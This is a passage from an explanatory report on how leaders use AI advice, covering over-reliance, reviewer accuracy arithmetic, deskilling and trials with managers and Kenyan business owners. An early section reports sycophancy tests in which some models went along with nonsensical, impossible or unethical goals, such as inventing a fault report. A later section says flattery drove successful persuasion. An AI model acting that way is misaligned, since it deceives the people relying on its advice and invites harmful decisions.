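Leaders also give vague or mistaken instructions, and a good adviser would notice. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 management scenarios, each with three of four possible kinds of ambiguity. In one, a company had to achieve an undefined "broad market adoption", and its investor's demands required features that its constitution banned. The researchers gave the models definitions and examples of all four kinds and told them to name exactly three.

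Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96 per cent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92, GPT-5.1 88 and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83. Naming three of the four kinds of ambiguity at random would score 75 per cent on average, so these results are weaker than they look. Gemini named all three correctly in 26 of the 30 scenarios, Claude in 23, GPT-5.1 in 19 and DeepSeek in 15, compared with seven or eight for guessing. The models were also told how many ambiguities to find, which real instructions don't state.

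Management experts then answered clarifying questions that Gemini had written, and the researchers added the answers to the instructions. An AI judge, whose scores people checked on a sample, rated the resulting advice better for every type of decision. The largest gain was in keeping to the stated constraints. This is partly to be expected, since a model can hardly follow constraints it hasn't been given, but it suggests that leaders should have a model write clarifying questions before they ask it for a recommendation.

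The researchers also tested for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by planting flaws in otherwise clear instructions. Some goals made no sense, such as counting 100 users in the first month as broad adoption of a global product. Some were impossible, such as moving half of all bottle customers to a new format while keeping every bottle sale. Others were unethical, such as inventing a report on the cause of a fault to meet a client's deadline. A model could accept the flaw, mention it but try to comply anyway, or refuse to continue without clarification. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions, while others tended to go along with them.

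This qualifies an advantage that Csaszar and colleagues saw in AI. They argued that a model has no social inhibitions about contradicting a chief executive, and GPT-4 produced 15 objections to a business school's plan when they asked for them. But a chief executive who doesn't suspect a flaw has no reason to ask for objections. That is when she most needs an adviser to raise them unprompted, and whether an AI does so may depend on which model her company bought.

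### The same advice for every firm

Advice that suits one company can be bad if its competitors receive it too. In 2024, Csaszar and colleagues worried that models trained on past text would reproduce conventional strategies. Evidence has since accumulated that different models behave alike. *CCD-Bench* (2025) reports that when 17 popular models chose between responses reflecting different cultures, all of them picked the Nordic one most often, at about twice the rate expected by chance.

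*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a larger test, in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. When asked what to study, the models recommended computer science in 90 per cent of answers. When asked how to invest $10,000, they recommended an index fund in 98 per cent of the answers that named anything. When told to avoid the obvious answer, they all switched to the same second choice. An independent recount of the data found slightly different figures but the same pattern. The questions weren't about company strategy, but the test is recent and covers far more models than the strategy study did.

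Giving every company the same advice can hurt them all, because they compete and the value of a strategy depends on how many others follow it. Uniform advice does little harm when one person's choice doesn't affect everyone else's, as when many people buy an index fund. But suppose ten firms must choose between a premium market worth 100 and a budget market worth 60, and the firms in each market share it equally. Each firm asks an AI, which correctly answers that the premium market is bigger, so all ten enter it and earn 10 each. A single firm in the budget market would have earned 60. If six had chosen premium and four budget, they would have earned about 17 and 15 each.

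Human consultants also follow fashions and sell similar advice to competitors. Neely argues that this consensus used to cost a consulting fee and is now free and instant, so more firms can follow it at the same time. Mistakes in the consensus also become harder to discover, because few firms still try anything else.

Collier found that the models' answers did change when they were given specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. Details should help a company that has data its competitors lack, although they changed the strategy models' answers only modestly. If each of the ten firms used a random number to enter the premium market with a probability of 60 per cent, they would earn about 16 each on average, compared with 10 when they all follow the same advice.

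## Over-reliance on AI advice and how it is measured

Bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the harm from an AI system's errors depends partly on the person who receives its advice. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person does not follow. Appropriate reliance keeps both low, which requires telling good advice from bad in each case. A chief executive who accepts everything from an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time will usually choose correctly, but her over-reliance is 100 per cent because she follows all of its wrong answers.

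### Trust, agreement and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. A minister may distrust a forecasting system and still follow it because she has no other forecast. Raees and Papangelis review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and argue that feelings of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Such feelings don't predict behaviour especially well either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed it, and so accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation.

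Counting how often people agree with an AI can mislead too. If a minister has already decided to close a maternity unit and the AI then recommends closure, her agreement doesn't show that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for this reason. In most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people therefore give an answer, see the AI's advice and can then change their answer.

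Suppose an official makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, each time recording an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and then making a final choice. In 20 of them the official is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the official switches in 12. Researchers call this rate, 60 per cent, the official's relative AI reliance. In another ten the official is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the official holds firm in seven, a relative self-reliance of 70 per cent. In the other 70 they agree from the start. Recording the first answer makes the measure cleaner, but people who have already committed to an answer may defend it harder than a leader who reads the recommendation first.

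### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Many organisations have a person review an AI's recommendations on the assumption that two judgements are better than one. With two options, one of them right, simple arithmetic shows when this works. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of its right advice that the reviewer accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong advice that the reviewer accepts. The reviewer can end up right by accepting right advice, which happens in *pa* of cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) of cases. Their joint accuracy is

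*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

The AI alone would be right in a share *p* of cases, so the reviewer adds accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) > *p*(1 − *a*).

She improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and she accepts 90 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice, joint accuracy is 0.675 + 0.1, or 77.5 per cent. If she accepts 80 per cent of the wrong advice, joint accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent, and the company would do better using the AI alone.

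The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its advice. Suppose the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer accepts 60 per cent of its wrong advice. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and she catches 20 of them. To be more accurate than the AI alone, she must reject fewer than 20 of the 950 right ones, which means accepting more than 97.9 per cent of them. A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad and rejects one recommendation in ten at random would reduce accuracy from 95 per cent to 86 per cent.

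Rearranging the condition gives the AI accuracy above which a reviewer does more harm than good:

*p* = (1 − *b*) / [(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)].

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides real values for *a* and *b*. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them professional dealers, whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Participants had advice from GPT-5.1, and the cars were chosen so that the model was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. One group saw only the model's verdict, while another also saw its explanations and its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details.

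| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Joint accuracy with a 75% accurate AI | Reviewer helps only if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, careful | 90% | 60% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Invented, less careful | 90% | 80% | 72.5% | 67% |
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 58% |
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict with explanations and separate verdicts | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 61% |

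Both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone, as did the two groups that saw only one of the additions. Across all four groups, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

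Review can still be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy, because the formula counts every error equally and some errors cost far more than others. Suppose an AI recommends 100 acquisitions, of which 95 would earn £10 million each and five would lose £100 million each. A board that accepts 90 per cent of the good deals and 60 per cent of the bad ones blocks 9.5 good deals and two bad ones on average. Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 87.5 per cent, but the board avoids £200 million in losses while giving up £95 million in profit. At these acceptance rates, review raises expected profit whenever a bad deal loses more than 4.75 times what a good one earns.

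### Whether explanations help

Leaders usually get reasons along with a recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading such reasons helps people catch errors. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether people in old census data earned above a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether students had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

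The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when they were given them. This increase was statistically significant only for the neutral explanations, and it tapered off when the style became extremely persuasive, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that the increase was at least as large when the AI's prediction was wrong as when it was right. Leaders may therefore be less wary of AI advice written in a calm, neutral style than of advice that is openly persuasive.

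Li and colleagues found that explanations written by GPT-4 had no significant effect on reliance either. In their experiment, 134 people predicted incomes with help from a statistical model that was right 76 per cent of the time, and 150 predicted whether defendants would reoffend with help from one that was right 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4 wrote an analysis of how each fact about the person might support the model's prediction. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly whether people saw these analyses one at a time, all at once or not at all. GPT-4 had no access to how the models made their predictions and was justifying answers it had been given, as a chatbot does when an executive asks it to write up the case for a decision.

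Explanations raised accuracy in the used-car experiment by about three percentage points. Participants accepted more of the AI's correct advice but did not get better at rejecting its wrong advice. Because the AI was right three times out of four, agreeing with it more often was enough to improve their scores.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help when they let people check the answer. For example, if an AI recommends closing a maternity unit because the unit had no doctor on 40 nights last year, the minister can check the rota, but she has no such record to consult if the AI adds that residents will soon get used to the longer drive.

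### Why people accept wrong advice

Fluent and confident text is persuasive whether or not it is true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The students knew that the model might be wrong. In one experiment, some students had four conversations in which the model argued for a wrong answer, and learned the correct answer after each. On a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the model still persuaded 61 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent when it had always been right.

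People learned from the adviser's record only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and an always-right one 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. They note that feedback in business is often late and hard to interpret, because the result of a decision depends on many things besides the advice. They also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which makes sycophancy a cause of over-reliance as well as of bad advice.

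*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. They may also read too much into agreement between AI verdicts. In the used-car experiment, people followed the advice more when they could see that the AI's verdict from the photographs matched its verdict from the technical details, although the AI was right just as often when the verdicts differed. A board that consults several similar models could make the same mistake, since the models may share an error.

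Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice because one assumes it is better than one's own judgement. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes an extreme form, cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer instead of thinking for themselves. In their experiment with 359 people, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 per cent. People who followed an AI at these rates would improve on its accuracy only if it was right less than about 73 per cent of the time, even if they found the right answer whenever they rejected a wrong one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people scored about 46 per cent unaided, 71 per cent with right advice and 31 per cent with wrong advice.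 Access to the chatbot made them more confident even when it was wrong.

Time pressure makes checking harder, and the Australian minister who had at most 43 minutes for two long files could not have checked much. But more time may not be enough, because Shaw and Nave found that wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without time pressure, and also when people had an incentive to be right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that incentives helped somewhat, with AI advice reducing accuracy by about 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11 when something was. The AI advice also made people less willing to admit that they didn't know. That matters to a board, which can often postpone a decision and ask for more evidence when it doesn't know enough.

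Checking also takes effort, which Raees and Papangelis say people weigh against the benefit of a right answer. That benefit shrinks as the AI improves. A reviewer who can spot 40 per cent of errors finds one in every ten checks if the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, but only one in every 50 if it is right 95 per cent of the time. Skipping the next check looks reasonable to a reviewer who has found no errors in the last 30.

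Fear of blame may also lead officials to over-rely on AI. Suppose an official who wrongly overrides the AI gets *k* times as much blame as one who wrongly follows it. If the official thinks the AI is wrong with probability *q*, overriding carries less expected blame only when *q* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 3, an official who wants to minimise blame will follow the AI even when 70 per cent sure that it is wrong. The same fear can instead make people reject good advice too easily, since a chief executive who loses money on a chatbot's advice may look more foolish than one who loses it on her own judgement. Volunteers in an online experiment have no career at risk, so cases in which officials approved software's output are better evidence of how blame affects reliance.

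### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI for years may lose the skill needed to notice its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

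The study was not a randomised trial, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so doctors may simply have been busier (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

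A Norwegian trial then found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had the AI and 27.2 per cent after they lost it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found such polyps in more patients while they had the AI, but their rate afterwards was not significantly higher than before. The trial included only six experienced doctors and used a different measure from the Polish study, so it can't rule out a small decline, but it makes one as large as the Polish study found less likely.

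Experiments on reasoning provide stronger evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people GPT-5 while they practised fractions, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. The loss was concentrated among people who had mostly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the difference between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between the people in them. The practice session also lasted only minutes, so the result may show missed practice more than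 the loss of an established skill.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and their earlier scores overestimated how well they would do alone. Similarly, a board's good record with AI may not show that its directors could still assess an acquisition without it. Even if the AI is always available, directors need that skill to catch its mistakes.

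### Rejecting advice that is right

People also ignore good advice from machines. A 2015 paper found that they forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. A 2019 paper found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, the opposite pattern, known as algorithm appreciation. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 analysis of many such studies that reconciles the two findings. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer a person. For example, they may accept an AI's stock forecast but want a human doctor to diagnose them, even if the AI is more accurate.

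*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines results from 76,142 people, found that consumers' average aversion to AI is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and depends strongly on the context and on how researchers measure it. Leaders could be more averse than consumers if they think their company is unique or overrate their own judgement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimate their competence rely on AI less appropriately.

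Over-reliance can look like the bigger problem when errors are counted as a share of each kind of advice, but not when they are counted as a share of all decisions. In the used-car experiment, people accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong advice and rejected only 28 per cent of the right advice. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so rejecting right advice led to errors in 20.8 per cent of all decisions, and accepting wrong advice led to errors in 15.3 per cent. A warning that made those participants more sceptical of all advice would have lowered their accuracy.

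### From car prices to strategy

These experiments need tasks with known answers, and leaders' hardest decisions don't have them. The participants also differ from leaders. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices or members of the public, often working on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Directors who know their industry may catch errors that a volunteer would miss. But people in the study by Marusich and colleagues still followed wrong advice even though they were told the right answer after every prediction, and a board gets far less help in learning when to distrust its adviser.

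The values of *a* and *b* will therefore be different in a boardroom, but the arithmetic still applies to any part of a decision that has a right answer. A ministry could plant factual errors in AI-written briefings, such as describing a fifty-minute drive as thirty minutes, and count how many its officials catch. It would need to plant many, because if officials caught eight out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 64 per cent.

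Nobody can compute *p* for the decision as a whole, because there are too few maternity closures to compare and the right choice depends partly on how safety, access and cost are weighted. A minister who rejects the AI's recommendation because she gives access more weight than it does is not under-relying on it, since the AI has not shown that her weights are wrong. She is over-relying on the AI if she accepts a recommendation based on weights she would have rejected had she seen them, even if every fact in it is correct.

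## Whether managers decide better with AI advice

Most people in the experiments on over-reliance were volunteers judging car prices or guessing incomes. A smaller group of studies gave managers, consultants and business owners AI advice on problems close to their own work and measured how well they performed with it.

### One share price over one month

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant looked at a recent chart of AI chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the forecast in small groups without AI and others to consult ChatGPT, who were told not to talk to their peers.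 Everyone then made a second forecast.

The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the managers who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, whereas discussion had made forecasts more accurate. The ChatGPT users had also become more likely to give figures with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence. The decimals are weak evidence of this, because a manager may have copied an exact figure from the chatbot.

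The experiment provides much better evidence about optimism than about accuracy. Hundreds of managers changed their forecasts, but the researchers compared all the forecasts with a single share price. That price evidently ended up so low that anything that lowered the forecasts improved them. Suppose that both groups began with an average forecast of $140, that this was an unbiased guess, and that the price typically moves by $17 in a month. After the consultations, the average would be $145.11 for the ChatGPT users and $137.80 for the other group. The ChatGPT users' average would be closer to the truth whenever the price ended above about $141.46, which would happen in 47 per cent of months even if their extra optimism had no basis. Repeating the experiment with many shares over many months would solve this problem, but recruiting 3,000 managers would not.

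The experiment also compared advice from ChatGPT with discussion among colleagues, and had no group that reconsidered the forecast without advice. The version of ChatGPT used had no live market data, which most chatbots can now look up. Parra-Moyano and his co-authors suggest that ChatGPT extended Nvidia's past rise into the future. If so, it might make managers too pessimistic about a share that had been falling. The researchers recommend using AI for a first assessment and then debating it with colleagues, which is sensible, but no group in the experiment tried it.

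### The same adviser for strong and weak businesses

Profits are a better test than forecasts because they depend on what people do with the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, many of whom sold food or clothes or ran farms. The businesses' profits averaged 19,550 shillings a month, roughly $140 at the time. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 written training guides. Both groups reported revenues and profits in up to three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards.

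On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. In the later surveys, monthly profits averaged 25,987 shillings for owners who had the adviser and 25,699 for those who did not, a gap of about 1 per cent. But results differed according to how well the business had been doing before the trial. Owners with the adviser did about 15 per cent better than owners without it in the stronger half of businesses, and nearly 10 per cent worse in the weaker half.

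The harm to weaker owners is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. If the adviser had no effect, a loss as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, and a gain as large as the one observed about 7 per cent of the time. A natural tendency for struggling businesses to recover can't explain the difference between the two groups, since it would affect owners with and without the adviser equally.

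*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the stronger and weaker halves of the business owners received much the same advice. It included generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas that suited their business. The weaker owners more often acted on the generic suggestions. Among the stronger owners, one with a cybercafe began renting out gaming accessories, and one with a car wash sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

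Cutting prices can greatly reduce profit when margins are thin. A shop that buys goods for 80 shillings and sells them for 100 makes 20 on each. If it cuts the price by 10 per cent, it makes only 10, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

A mixed set of suggestions can produce a split like the one in Kenya even if the advice is harmless on average. Suppose the adviser makes ten suggestions. Four would each raise profits by 5 per cent, and the other six would each lower them by 3 per cent. An owner who adopts three at random gains 0.6 per cent on average. One who picks three good suggestions gains 15 per cent, and one who picks three bad ones loses 9 per cent.

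Otis and his co-authors conclude that the stronger owners had better judgement about which advice to follow. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," one of them, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School, adding that human coaches might help to fill the gap. But the stronger owners may also have had more money, and stocking a new product takes cash upfront, while cutting a price doesn't. The researchers randomised only access to the adviser, so the trial can't separate the effect of judgement from that of money. A newer model with access to the shop's accounts might warn against the price cut, whereas the adviser in the trial had only what owners typed into WhatsApp.

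### Consultants and product developers

In an earlier experiment, weaker performers gained most. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short lesson in writing prompts. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that on tasks about developing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the work, were about 25 per cent faster and received grades about 32 per cent higher. Those who had scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the upper half.

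Another task was a difficult case about brand strategy, in which consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and had the lesson.

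This single case can't show how often AI misleads professionals. The consultants failed because they trusted an analysis that looked complete. A current model might well find the clue that GPT-4 missed, but a better model's omissions, though rarer, could be just as hard to notice.

A difference in how the two groups had to use the AI's output may explain why the consultants in the lower half gained and the weaker Kenyan owners lost. On the product tasks, consultants could submit the AI's text with few changes and were graded on that text. The owners had to choose among the AI's suggestions, carry some out and accept the effects on their businesses. The comparison is loose, since a below-average consultant at a leading firm is still a highly trained professional.

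In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) examined how people produce ideas separately from how they choose between them. In 2024, staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas to meet real needs in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4 or, in the July sessions, GPT-4o. Expert graders scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. The final version of the paper, released in 2026, covers 791 people.

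Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and took 16.4 per cent less time than one person without it. But the difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance. Boards already bring together people with different expertise, so the comparison between pairs may be more relevant to directors.

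Each person or pair had to write five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time and AI users about 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The AI users still produced better proposals because they started with better ideas. For example, if the best of five ideas scores 7 and the other four score 5, someone who picks the best one half the time averages 6. If AI raises every score by one point but people pick the best idea only 37 per cent of the time, they average 6.74. They would have averaged 7 if they had still picked it half the time, so poorer choices removed about a quarter of the gain.

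Dell'Acqua and his co-authors suggest that the AI may have flattered people's early ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. Unlike the managers forecasting Nvidia's price, the AI users became less confident. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect to place in the top tenth. AI advice therefore does not always cause overconfidence, though the two experiments measured confidence differently.

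The grades may favour AI somewhat, because individuals with AI wrote nearly 890 words, compared with about 380 for those without it, and graders may have rewarded the extra detail. Nobody measured whether the products sold. Procter & Gamble gave money to the researchers' institute, and four of the authors worked for the company. The researchers also left the most senior participants out of the random assignment, which is a larger limitation for the question of how leaders decide.

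### Beating the person and beating both

A manager with AI advice may do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would without her. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it "human augmentation" when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when they do better than either alone. Its analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 is the one that Mishra and colleagues cite. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators.

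To put different tasks on one scale, both analyses use Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI outscores about 74 per cent of people without it.

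| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Studies | 106 experiments in 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Person with AI compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI advice improved people's performance, but people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people used the same kind of AI help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent.

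The wider data follow the same pattern. People working with AI did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the Kenyan trial, although the owners there differed in past profits rather than in measured skill at the task.

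The 2024 analysis found losses of 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gains of 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. When people create something, they can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance.

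In the 2026 data, AI alone clearly beat people alone on decision tasks, but the two were about level on creation tasks. A stronger AI is harder to improve on, which may also partly explain why people and AI together did badly on decision tasks. Neither analysis can separate this effect from that of how people and AI divided the work. Strategic decisions also involve both kinds of task, since someone has to think of a midwife-run maternity unit before a minister can choose it.

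Requiring people with AI to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, because researchers know which was better only after scoring both. If an organisation had equal numbers of hotel reviews and bird photographs to classify and had to use one arrangement for everything, the AI alone would average 73 per cent, people alone 68 per cent, and people with the AI 79.5 per cent. A leader who does not know where the AI is stronger may reasonably keep both involved. Whether the AI would do better without her matters only if she could hand over the decision. If the law requires her to decide personally, she needs to know whether its advice makes her decisions better than they would be without it.

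The 2026 analysis reaches similar conclusions to the 2024 one, though it covers almost entirely different studies. One difference is that it found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Workers hired online gained less than other participants, so experiments with them may understate how much professionals benefit. These are associations across studies that differ in many other ways, so they can't establish what caused the gains.

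AI agents did nearly all of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. A model from another company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the extracted results. A bigger uncertainty is that smaller experiments reported larger gains, so the true improvement over people alone may be less than 0.53. The comparison with the better of person and AI uses only 54 experiments, and removing the most unusual ones reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

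The analysis covers people in general, not just managers, and includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers are probably a few generations old. Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested newer models on management problems, but scored only the advice and did not measure what managers did with it. Stronger models should give managers better advice, but managers will then find it harder to improve on what the AI would do alone.

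### A more controlling style

AI can change the kind of solution a manager chooses as well as its quality. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* reports that managers who used ChatGPT on a problem about employees' behaviour and working conditions were more likely to propose controlling solutions than people-centred ones. If nurses keep arriving late, for example, a controlling manager might introduce electronic sign-in and penalties, while a people-centred one might ask why and learn that the first bus arrives after the shift begins.

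The researchers blame AI's focus on efficiency and predictability, and warn that controlling management does little for employees' engagement or trust. They studied what managers proposed, not what happened to staff afterwards, and some problems do call for control, such as a nurse who skips safety checks. Their result also seems at odds with the finding by Romasanta and colleagues that models nearly always favour helping workers over replacing them. A model may endorse helping workers as a general strategy but still suggest rules and monitoring for a specific problem because it knows nothing about the people involved. A manager could tell it about the bus only if she had already asked the nurses.

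### When the advice helps

In these studies, AI helped most when people could use its output as finished work or raw material, as with the product proposals. It did most harm when good advice required information it had missed or didn't have, such as the point buried in the interview notes or a shop's thin margins. People could then benefit only if they noticed what was missing. This pattern is a reasonable hypothesis, but it comes from only a handful of studies with different participants and older models.

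For the maternity unit, this suggests that the minister risks little by asking an AI for more options. She can discard a bad one in a few minutes, and the midwife-run unit might be among the good ones. Accepting a recommendation to close the unit is riskier if the AI has no record that the town's only ambulance is often away at night. A minister who knows the town may notice the omission, but one who took office last month probably won't, even though she has more reason to ask for advice.

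Using AI only to generate options may still harm the final choice, since the AI users at Procter & Gamble were worse at picking their best idea. A ministry could have one group of officials develop options with AI and a separate group compare them. This should help if people choose badly because the AI has praised their ideas, but the second group could do even worse if the problem is that people don't understand ideas they haven't worked out themselves.

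## Whether showing both sides works better than giving a verdict

A minister who uses AI to think of options still has to choose between them. The AI can recommend one, or it can give the arguments for and against each and let her decide.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for leaving out the verdict. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster.

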